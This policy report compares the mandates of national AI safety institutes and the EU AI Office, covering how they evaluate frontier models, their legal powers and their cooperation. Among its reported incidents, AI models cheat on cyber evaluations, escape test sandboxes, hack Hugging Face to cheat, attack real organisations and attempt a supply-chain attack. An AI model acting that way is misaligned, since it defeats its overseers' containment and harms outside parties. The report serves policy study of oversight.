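# Unequal mandates of national AI safety institutes and their effect on cooperation

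## What are AI safety institutes, and what network links them?

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research the risks those models pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023. Nine countries and the European Union now belong to a network of these bodies, which first met in November 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Some members created a new institute, while others gave the work to an existing office. Their mandates, the tasks and legal powers their governments have given them, differ widely. The EU AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act on general-purpose models, can fine companies. The British and American institutes test models by agreement with developers, and several smaller members mostly coordinate.

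The institutes all study frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given time. At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, governments defined these as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) reproduces this definition. Because it refers to "today's" models, a model leaves the frontier when better ones overtake it, and an institute that wants to know what the frontier can do has to start again with each major release.

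### From the request to the report

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In spring 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (the UK institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) evaluated how well Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the American company Anthropic had announced on 7 April, could attack computer systems. The UK institute published the results in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) had explained the institute's general method and warned that parts of it were still an ideal.

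Under that method, the staff first select models likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. Their rough guide is the amount of computing power used in training, because more computing power tends to produce more capable models. The institute acknowledges that this rule could miss other risky systems.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that no British law lets the UK's AI Security Institute compel a company to share a model, so the institute relies on voluntary agreements. *Updates on AISI's work*, the institute's running index of its publications, lists voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, a research memorandum with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. In all of these, the institute mainly seeks pre-deployment access, which is permission to test a model before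 its release, while the developer can still fix weak safeguards. It had begun such tests by February 2024. Companies can also withhold this access. In September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026), Anthropic left the institute out of a pre-release evaluation for the first time.

The level of access can also vary. An institute may only be able to send the model questions and read its replies ("black-box" access), or it may see the model's inner workings ("white-box" access). It may receive the version the company has already tuned or an earlier one. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, an article for the OECD's AI policy site, argue that thorough testing may need more than the black-box access companies usually offer.

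Before testing, institute staff work out how a model could lead to harm. For cyberattacks, they ask how a given coding skill could lead to an attack on critical infrastructure, for example, and who would be using the model. If they are worried about inexperienced attackers, they have to write the test questions as such a person would. Working this out in detail often requires secret information about real threats, which is one reason for a state body to do it.

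The testing runs in tiers because developers close to a release leave little time. In the first tier, the institute gives the model large sets of questions and tasks, and a second language model grades the open answers against expert-written rubrics. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and reporting. If the results look worrying or surprising, staff begin a second tier, which lasts one to two weeks. They work by hand to draw more ability out of the model and devise new attacks on its safeguards. In the third tier, which can take several weeks, domain experts probe the model at length, and the institute may run trials comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search.

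Much of the cyber testing uses "capture the flag" challenges, a format from security competitions. Testers hide a "flag" in a target computer system, and the model has to find it on its own using software tools. Scoring is simple because the model either finds the flag or does not. A harder format simulates a whole multi-step attack across a purpose-built network. The institute reported that Mythos Preview showed continued improvement in the first format and significant improvement in the second, and judged the model a step up from earlier frontier models.

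A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because it may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to bring it out. Testers therefore vary the prompts, add tools, give the model extra training and try to break its safeguards. They keep the practice tasks separate from the scored ones, since mixing them would inflate the result, and then compare the score with those of people and other models. The institute said in 2024 that it still had a long way to go before it could claim that its tests drew out everything a determined user could. In 2026 it showed that raising the cap on an agent's computing power changes the measured capability, and in July it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. During one routine cyber evaluation, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations, and in October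 the institute published an investigation of why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

The institute reports its findings at the end of testing. Before a release, the developer can use them to strengthen its safeguards, and the institute may also publish them, as it did for Mythos Preview. The institute does not certify models as safe because it considers the science too young to support that claim with confidence. In *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, compared the institutes with the US agency that crash-tests cars and awards them stars, and imagined developers advertising that a model had passed. That would require the institutes to agree on what passing means, which they have not yet done.

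### How ten members came together

The British government announced the Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit in November. The United States announced its institute the same month and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Japan followed in February 2024.

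Pairs of countries then began signing agreements. The UK and the US signed one in April 2024 that covered joint testing, staff exchanges and shared access to models. When the UK institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release that June, the US institute also received the evaluation. CSIS saw a wider network as the logical next step, because institutes could save time and money by dividing up their research, and common definitions would spare a developer from having to prove a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions.

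On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, held in Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which set out a "shared ambition to develop an international network". The network first met in San Francisco that November, with the US institute as chair. Its ten members were the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, France, the European Union, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but did not become founding members. Kenya had not signed, but the US government announced in September that Kenya would take the last place. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) listed the same ten members. France is represented twice, by its own institute and through the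 EU. Germany remains outside the network, although it issued a joint statement on advanced AI safety with the UK in June 2026.

The network, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, took its present name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The official explanation, in the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025), is that the change reflects the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. This explanation is thin, and the announcement uses the word "safety" only in the old name, while its ministerial quotation is about trust. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name*, a report for the trade news service MLex, describe the change as one in a series. The UK institute had replaced "Safety" with "Security" in February 2025, and the US institute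 had dropped the word that June. These earlier changes make a political motive plausible, but the announcement doesn't mention one.

At the same meeting, the UK became Network Coordinator. The government described the job as helping to shape rigorous approaches to measuring AI. The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) ties the role to 2026, so it may have a fixed term. Neither text gives the coordinator authority over other members.

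### What the network is in law

The network is not based on a treaty. CSIS treats the Seoul Statement, which only declares intent, as the network's founding document. The statement's signatories "affirm" and "articulate", and the steps they foresee "may include" exchanging evaluations and sharing information about models "as appropriate". Commitments worded this loosely would be difficult to breach. CSIS noted at the time that the text defines no specific goals or mechanisms for working together.

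The network's launch added little detail. Its mission statement, published by Canada's ISED as *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), describes the members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which is broad enough to include a regulator such as the EU AI Office. NIST's *U.S. Department of Commerce & U.S. Department of State Launch the International Network* (2024) quotes another passage describing the network as "intended to be a forum", and leaves governance, structure and the timing of meetings for the members to discuss.

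The network did not acquire a budget of its own. The American fact sheet announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content, such as deepfakes, but the money came from individual governments and foundations, each of which kept its own programme. The United States pledged $3.8 million through its aid agency, Korea $1.8 million a year for four years, and the Knight Foundation $3 million. The December 2025 announcement and the two 2026 updates contain no common budget, permanent secretariat or voting rule. Members can ignore the network's guidance without breaking any obligation. Any legal power an institute has comes from its own country, and membership does not extend that power to anyone else.

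### The first wave and the members outside it

Araujo and colleagues sorted the early institutes into types in October 2024, and their grouping is still in use. They called the UK, US and Japanese institutes the "first wave". All three are government bodies, which gives them money, legitimacy and sometimes access to secret information. They have specialist technical staff and a clear mandate limited to the safety of advanced AI, but no regulatory powers. Their work centres on evaluations, and their research, standards and cooperation with other bodies build on these.

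Araujo and colleagues see the lack of enforcement powers as partly an advantage, because an institute that cannot punish anyone stays small, avoids some of the politics and can concentrate on technical work. They also suspect that government backing helps, because a company that refuses a government body's request risks stricter legislation later. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control over AI, uses the same grouping and describes the drawback that first-wave institutes can neither force a developer to pause a deployment nor impose sanctions, so their influence depends on political backing and industry cooperation.

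Araujo and colleagues class the EU AI Office as contemporary with the first wave of institutes but distinct from it, because the Office regulates the EU's AI market. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024) argues that the Office is not an AI safety institute, because the Commission designed it around the AI Act and gave it an institute's duties only later, when the network was formed. Araujo and colleagues counter that the Office has an AI safety unit, treats evaluations as a core activity and represents the EU among the institutes. Neither source disputes that the Office does an institute's work and has regulatory powers, which set it apart from the other nine.

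France did not fit the first wave either, because its programme put innovation beside safety, and Araujo and colleagues wondered whether it might begin a second wave. Singapore had converted an existing research centre, and Canada had announced an institute but published little about it. Araujo and colleagues described both as "potentially similar" to the first wave. Their classification does not include Korea, Australia or Kenya.

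The typology describes the institutes' legal form well but is a poor guide to their ability. In the autumn of 2024, the UK, US and Japanese institutes all had the same legal position, but the UK institute had published substantial evaluations, the US institute had detailed plans, and Japan's had announced that it would do no research and development of its own and would draw on its partners' tests. Variengien and Martinet identified differences in legal mandates, technical capacity and the type of access to models as obstacles to cooperation. They traced the gap in capacity largely to money, since public bodies compete for engineers with very rich companies.

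The network's members can be compared on four things. Legal authority determines whether an institute can demand a model or only request it. Money and staff limit how many models it can test and how deeply. Technical skill determines whether it can write new tests or must run other people's. Access is what it actually gets to examine, and when. A member can be strong in one and weak in another. In September 2024 the EU AI Office had, on paper, a firmer legal claim to see models than any other member, but more than 100 days after the office's launch it had not yet hired a head for its AI safety unit. The UK institute had no legal claim but had been testing models before their release since the previous winter.

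## What may the British and American institutes do?

The UK institute and the US center both rely on voluntary agreements. Each sits inside a government department whose minister can change its task without the legislature's approval. British ministers narrowed their institute's task once, in 2025. American officials have intervened far more often, and in 2026 the US center lost two directors, cut back its public reports on models and came under the informal direction of the White House.

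### The UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. No act of Parliament created it, so ministers can widen, narrow or close it by their own decision. Its stated mission is "to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced ...". Its researchers monitor AI development, evaluate risks to national security and public safety, and work on remedies, including safeguards, alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend) and control (limiting the damage if alignment fails). The institute also works with developers, briefs policymakers and shares its findings with allies.

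The mission refers to "governments" in the plural, which makes helping other countries part of the institute's ordinary job.

Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, announced the institute's change of name from "Safety" to "Security" in February 2025. Under the new remit, the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed its work, but only modestly. The institute still lists alignment and control among its research areas, and its featured work includes a study, published in *Science*, of how conversational AI persuades people, a subject not closely related to weapons or hacking.

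The institute gets access to models through agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, rather than through legal powers. The companies benefit too, since the institute's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. The institute advertises "priority access to top models" to potential recruits. No law guarantees that priority, and it also depends on the American government. In September 2026 the White House asked American developers to withhold new models from the institute, and access resumed 17 days later.

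The British institute would need legislation to turn its requests into demands. In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. As of November 2026, more than two years after Labour took office, Parliament had not given the institute the power to make demands.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to gain influence another way, by helping to write the requirements for British firms that test AI used in critical infrastructure. They also want the UK Accreditation Service to certify the firms that meet those requirements. Cavanaugh and Camilleri argue that even this would take a "conscious political decision", because the institute's present remit is security research.

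### Three names for the US center

Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes the Biden administration's original 2023 institute as an office for understanding and defining the risks of AI systems and giving guidance on reducing them. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, leading companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with the institute and to follow the administration's guidelines for tests and transparency reports.

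On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The department made the center "industry's primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI and gave it six tasks:

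- develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
- sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security, concentrating on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons;
- assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition;
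- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including hidden backdoors;
- develop test methods and run evaluations with other agencies, including the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence services;
- represent American interests abroad and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

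The sixth task is hard to reconcile with the center's membership of the network, because a fellow member, the EU AI Office, is a foreign regulator of American technologies. The American list also has no counterpart to the British mission of informing "governments". Its international tasks are to defend national interests and secure US "dominance" of AI standards.

Commentators at the time disagreed about how deep the change went. Carvao (2025) saw a pivot away from "long-term risk mitigation and public accountability" and towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw a "continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" (*Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*).

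MacKenzie had a good case on testing, since the center kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its evaluations of dangerous capabilities. But the center's later priorities fit Carvao's reading better. By December 2025 it was expanding to carry out seventeen tasks under the administration's AI Action Plan, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities*. In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed five areas the center was concentrating on: spreading AI through the US economy, shaping international conditions in favour of American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting the secure deployment of American AI, and protecting it from adversaries. The list has no separate entry for dangers that American models might pose of their own accord, such as acting against their operators' instructions. These could fall under "secure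 deployment", but a safety institute would probably have put them first.

The American center got its third name in autumn 2026. Trump had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). NIST's general topic page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), used the new term by 30 September, and by 12 October news agencies were calling the center the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

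This renaming left the mandate almost untouched. In late November 2026, NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still listed the six tasks from Lutnick's June 2025 instructions, with "SI" in place of "AI". The only other difference is that the center now works with "NIST staff" in two places where Commerce had named NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. Who directed the center and how much it told the public did change during 2026.

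### The pre-release reviews

The center gets unreleased models the same way the UK institute does. In 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI covering tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research. The agreements build on earlier partnerships, which the center renegotiated to match Lutnick's directives, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in May the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the three agreements, without explanation.

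The center also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's buying. According to NIST, the center supports the evaluation of AI systems at the point of purchase under this agreement. This may give the center leverage, because companies that want federal customers have a commercial reason to cooperate.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which ordered a wider system of reviews. It gave three departments 60 days to build the system: the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA).

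A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as a "covered frontier model". The answer depends on classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the NSA sets the threshold. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. Earlier drafts of the executive order set the period at 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

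Every step is voluntary. A clause in the order rules out using it to create mandatory licensing or preclearance for new models, so the order gives no one, including the center, the power to require either.

The order does not mention the center. The center's only formal route into the process is through the commerce secretary, whom the three lead departments must consult and who acts through the director of NIST. The center's mandate covers unclassified evaluations, but the tests that decide a model's status are classified. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) notes that in practice the center has a role in the administration's testing of models before deployment. The order still gives the main decision to an intelligence agency.

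It is hard to establish how the reviews work from day to day. Gizmodo, a technology news site, described a fight inside the White House in June over who would review the most powerful models and how much of the work the public would see. On 4 August, three days after the 60-day deadline, Senator Mark Warner's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026) announced a letter from five Democratic senators complaining of haphazard responses to models from Anthropic and OpenAI and opaque standards for judging a model's risk to national security. The senators belong to the opposition, so their criticism may be somewhat exaggerated. But Warner is vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee and would not ordinarily need to ask in public how such a process works. In September Trump added a voluntary safety pact that asked leading companies for "tremendous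 self-policing". Two months later the administration had still not explained how it would monitor compliance.

### Two directors in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the center, but replaced him with Chris Fall within days. Accounts differ on whether Burns had started the job. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department picked Fall while Burns was still being hired, and that an official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go another way. Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, wrote that Burns had been in the job for four days. According to the *Washington Post*, as cited by the trade publication MeriTalk, the White House acted once it realised that Burns had worked for Anthropic.

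The *Post*'s explanation is plausible, though the department has not confirmed it. Transformer also partly attributes the removal to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Whatever the motive, the episode shows that the center's leadership depends on the approval of political officials.

Fall served for three months. On 20 July the Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). A department official said the appointment had been interim from the start, according to ExecutiveGov, and the department expected to name a new director within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting head. In early November the center still had no permanent leader.

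### What the center stopped publishing

In June 2026 administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on the models it reviews while the government put the executive order into effect. The *Wall Street Journal* reported this from unnamed sources, and Gizmodo repeated it. Members of both parties objected to the pause. On 30 June Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, sent a letter asking for publication to resume (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He wrote to Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, rather than to Lutnick, whose department houses the center. This suggests that he already thought the decision lay with the two White House officials.

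On 13 August, Khanna raised concerns with Lutnick that the center had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026).

The Associated Press went too far in November when it wrote that the center "has stopped publishing its research". The center's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, so the center did not stop reporting on Chinese models altogether. In October it joined the NSA and CISA in issuing guidance on preparing for and managing AI-related incidents (NSA, 2026). On 24 November it released a draft guide to measuring "uplift", meaning how much a model's help improves what people can do, and invited comments until 22 February 2027 (announced in NIST's *Towards Best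 Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026).

The center still explains how to test a model, but it has become much less open about what its tests find. Other members of the network can adopt an American method from a published guide, but they cannot check their own findings against the center's unpublished results unless Washington shares them privately. The UK institute's public report on Mythos Preview shows that a body with no more legal power than the center can publish such results.

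### The White House moves in

Reuters reported on 12 October, citing the news site The Information, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A senior Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the center, which would date their involvement to around the time of Burns's removal. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions.

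By 8 November, the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press on condition of anonymity. The center formally remains part of NIST.

These moves came during a wider reorganisation. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). According to Open Magazine, it is meant to bring together federal work on AI and the government's dealings with industry and public groups. The same month Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as the administration's AI czar. Clayton's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the American lead. The White House later confirmed that Trump had formally established the Force and commissioned a report on AI risks from his science advisers. It is unclear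 how the center fits into these changes, because the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about it.

Critics see the move as a loss of independence. According to the Associated Press, they worry that politics could shape decisions on matters from cybersecurity to biological weapons, and that officials could alter or mute the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make such policy. The worry has some basis, since officials had already replaced a director within days and halted reports in the events of April and June. But the center never had much independence, since it has always answered to the commerce secretary, a political appointee, and no law protects its director or its right to publish.

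Other observers think that being closer to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The executive order somewhat supports this view, because it does not mention the center and gives the main decision to the NSA. Officials who work beside Kratsios and Cairncross may have more say over the reviews than they would inside NIST. As of November, the center's allocation was still $10 million a year.

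Both readings could be right, since the center may gain influence inside the government while its published judgements lose credibility outside it. The loss of credibility would affect foreign institutes more, because they take no part in the White House's discussions and have to decide how far to trust American results.

### The bill to put the center into law

Congress could settle part of this. On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would establish the center in statute. The secretary of commerce could then no longer abolish or redefine it by announcement. The bill would also rename the center again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

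Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, compared with the up to $10 million that Congress provided for 2026. Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to approve the funds each year. Obernolte called the figure "insufficient" for the center's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the center would need. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the bill's cap on the number of "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured a larger sum but did not want to endanger the bill's progress.

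The proposal has industry support, including from OpenAI, which has urged policymakers to give the center more money and backing. Its prospects may depend on which other measures are attached to it. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, are also drafting a broader package that would combine a statute for the center with safety provisions for frontier models and federal preemption, or overriding, of many state AI laws. Preemption is likely to attract far more opposition than the center does.

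Roll Call's account of the committee's bill covers the center's legal footing, funding and staff, and mentions no power to compel a developer to submit a model. If the bill passed in that form, the center would be harder to dismantle but would still need developers' agreement to test their models. The bill does not appear to have become law. In June Obernolte was still talking about getting it ready for the House floor, and in late November the center was using the name the administration gave it, not the one in the bill.

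## What can the EU AI Office do that the other members cannot?

The EU AI Office can demand documents from a developer and test its model without the developer's agreement. The European Commission, of which the Office is a part, can take the model off the European market and fine the company. The British and American institutes have no equivalent powers. The powers apply to general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, and took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. By early December the Commission had announced using only one of them, the power to demand information.

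### From documents to fines

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission request the technical documents that every provider of a general-purpose model has to keep. The Act places extra duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and the Commission may also ask them for records of how they assess and reduce that risk. It may request any other information it needs to judge whether a company is obeying the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A company's lawyers may send the reply, but the company remains responsible for it.

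If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office may evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It must first consult the AI Board, on which the member states sit. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk to the EU, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts. The Commission can require access through an API (the interface other software uses to query a model) or by other technical means, including source code.

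The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, explains what this access may include. The Commission can ask for the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and for access to the computers that host it. Its testers may inspect and change the system's state while interacting with it, and may get every level of access the company gives its own employees. The Commission can also make the company switch off logging that would record the testers' work, which presumably stops the company from learning the tests and preparing its next model for them. The UK institute would have to negotiate each of these.

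Under Article 93, the Commission may ask a company to comply with its basic duties, such as keeping documentation, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It may also ask for safeguards against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Office therefore has to be able to run a convincing evaluation before the Commission can ask for those safeguards.

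The implementing regulation also lets the Commission keep a model off the market as an interim measure, before opening a case, if it sees a likely infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage. Article 93 has no such provision, and a company might argue that an implementing regulation cannot create one.

Article 93 speaks of "requests", but a company that ignores one risks a fine. Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that intentionally or negligently does any of the following:

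- infringes the relevant provisions of the Act;
- fails to answer a request for information, or gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer;
- fails to carry out a measure requested under Article 93;
- fails to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

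Suppose a company with a turnover of €30 billion last year sells a model with systemic risk in the EU, and the scientific panel warns the Commission that the model can help attackers shut down power stations. The Commission asks for the company's risk assessment and sets a deadline. The company leaves out a test that went badly, and the Commission could already fine it for the incomplete answer. The AI Office then consults the Board, evaluates the model and confirms the panel's warning. The Commission requests stronger safeguards.

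The company can still settle through a "structured dialogue" with the Office, which the Act provides for. If the company offers adequate commitments there, the Commission may make them binding and take no further action. If the company refuses, the Commission can open proceedings and send preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes, and may see the documents that the findings mention. After that, the Commission can fine the company up to 3% of €30 billion, or €900 million.

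For a large developer, the maximum fine of 3% of annual turnover is about eleven days' sales, so losing the European market would probably worry it more. The fine could hit a small developer much harder, because the limit is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A developer that turns over €200 million a year could be fined 7.5% of that.

The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a new request for information, restarts this period, but the total cannot exceed ten years unless a court case suspends the period.

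### The requests of 2026

The Commission first requested information under Article 91 on 24 August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, describes the letters in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They were titled "Simple request for information", but Mätzler found them more complicated than the title suggests. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties to assess and reduce that risk. Mätzler recalls the Office's supervision before August as "very cooperative" and thinks the Office now expects companies to have their paperwork ready.

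The questions covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not tell Euractiv which companies had received them.

Two accidents during the summer had made the questions about safety more urgent. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a secure test environment. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then hacked into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to cheat on the evaluation they were taking. Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

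Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating the companies. The Office had judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays the Euronews report. The same day, Virkkunen said in Dublin that the Office had asked companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

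By late November the Commission had asked for more information. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), which summarises a report by the news service Rapporteur, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the two companies had changed their practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, an issue that goes well beyond the two accidents.

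On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

The implementing regulation allows the Commission to request information, run evaluations and ask for remedies without opening proceedings. Proceedings are the route to a fine, so opening them would mean that the Commission thinks it may have grounds for one.

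### Unreleased models and the research exemption

The Act's rules on general-purpose models bind any company that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so they cover the models OpenAI and Anthropic sell in Europe. It is much less clear whether the Commission can demand access to unreleased models, which the UK institute gets by agreement.

Article 92 of the EU AI Act refers only to "the general-purpose AI model concerned" and does not mention release, so whether it covers unreleased models depends on the rest of the Act. Press accounts such as Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, have therefore been too confident in reporting that the Commission can evaluate models before release.

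Article 2 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its provider places it on the market or puts it into service. On a plain reading, the Act does not cover a model that exists only in a company's laboratory. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion applies to the two accidents, because both happened during tests.

There is a good argument that a developer could come under the AI Act by using its strongest unreleased model inside its own business. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains when a model counts as being on the market because its provider has built it into its own system. It makes an exception for models used purely for internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk. The argument would be easier to make if the work took place in Europe and harder if American staff used the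 model on American servers, which is probably the usual case.

Another argument rests on Article 55, which obliges providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the "development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. If development counts, the obligation also covers how a company tests its models. The people who spoke to Bloomberg made roughly this argument when they suggested that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

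Whether the exclusion in Article 2 applies may also depend on release dates, because it covers work done before a model reaches the market. One of the OpenAI models that escaped was Sol, which Stan calls a flagship. If Sol was already on sale in the EU at the time, the exclusion would not obviously cover OpenAI's later tests of it.

Article 2's exclusion also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". That phrase is meant for planned trials outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agents to get out. I would not expect a case to succeed by arguing that the agents' attacks on real organisations count as such testing.

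The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported on 9 October that Virkkunen considers the existing rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents. The dispute is still open, and a court may have to settle it, but some of the Commission's powers depend on the answer more than others. To ask OpenAI how it contains its models, the Commission needs only to show that the information bears on OpenAI's compliance for a model that the Act covers. OpenAI has such models on sale, so these requests look fairly safe from challenge. A fine for the escape itself would be easier to challenge, because the Commission would have to prove that the company broke a duty that applied during the test. A demand to hand over a model that OpenAI had never released would be the hardest of the three to defend.

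Euractiv has also reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the AI Act. This suggests that the company thought the Act might cover the incident, although a cautious company might notify the Commission even if it thought otherwise.

### What the Office may pass to other institutes

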